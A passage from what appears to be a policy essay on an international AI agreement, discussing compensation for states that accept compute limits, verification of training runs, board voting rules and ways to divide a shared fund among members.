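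For this reason chips are a poor reward for the states most tempted to break the limit, and cash or finished applications are safer. Where a country does need computing power, members could provide it remotely and check for large training runs. But the provider would then learn something about what a foreign ministry or company is doing, which doesn't happen with cash. A hospital in Accra might accept these checks from a regional centre with strict confidentiality rules but not from an American cloud company, while a defence ministry would refuse them from either.

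Some sharing involves no such trade-off. The United States gives other governments, including China's, tracking data that helps prevent satellite collisions, because a collision would endanger everyone's satellites. Tools that find and repair software flaws could work the same way if members shared the repairs but kept the attack methods to themselves.

### A share of the money and a say in the rules

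Money would not satisfy the Congolese foreign minister's demand to help write the standards. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, a country could receive generous payments and still have to close a laboratory because the United States and China had lowered a threshold.

One reply is that powerful states will not join a body that can outvote them. To address this, Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries and others for countries that have no frontier developers. Membership would change as more countries caught up, so the list of privileged states would at least not be permanent, unlike the nuclear treaty's. They also warn that delegates might try to use the organisation to learn the leading companies' secrets.

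Non-frontier states could have a say without being able to veto every decision. A small group could order an emergency halt, while permanent changes to the cap or the list of monitored facilities would require separate majorities of frontier and non-frontier states, much as the ozone fund requires support from both rich and poor countries. Decisions about money could also require both majorities, since they are rarely urgent.

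Those decisions would be contentious. Dennis and colleagues ask whether states should get equal shares or shares based on population. In an invented fund of $10 billion a year with 190 member states, equal shares would give India and Zambia about $53 million each. Dividing the fund by population would give India about $1.8 billion and Zambia about $26 million. Paying by need would favour Zambia again, while paying for forgone capability would favour India. Each rule has a reasonable argument for it, but if the donors chose alone, they would presumably pick the one that bought the most restraint for the least money.
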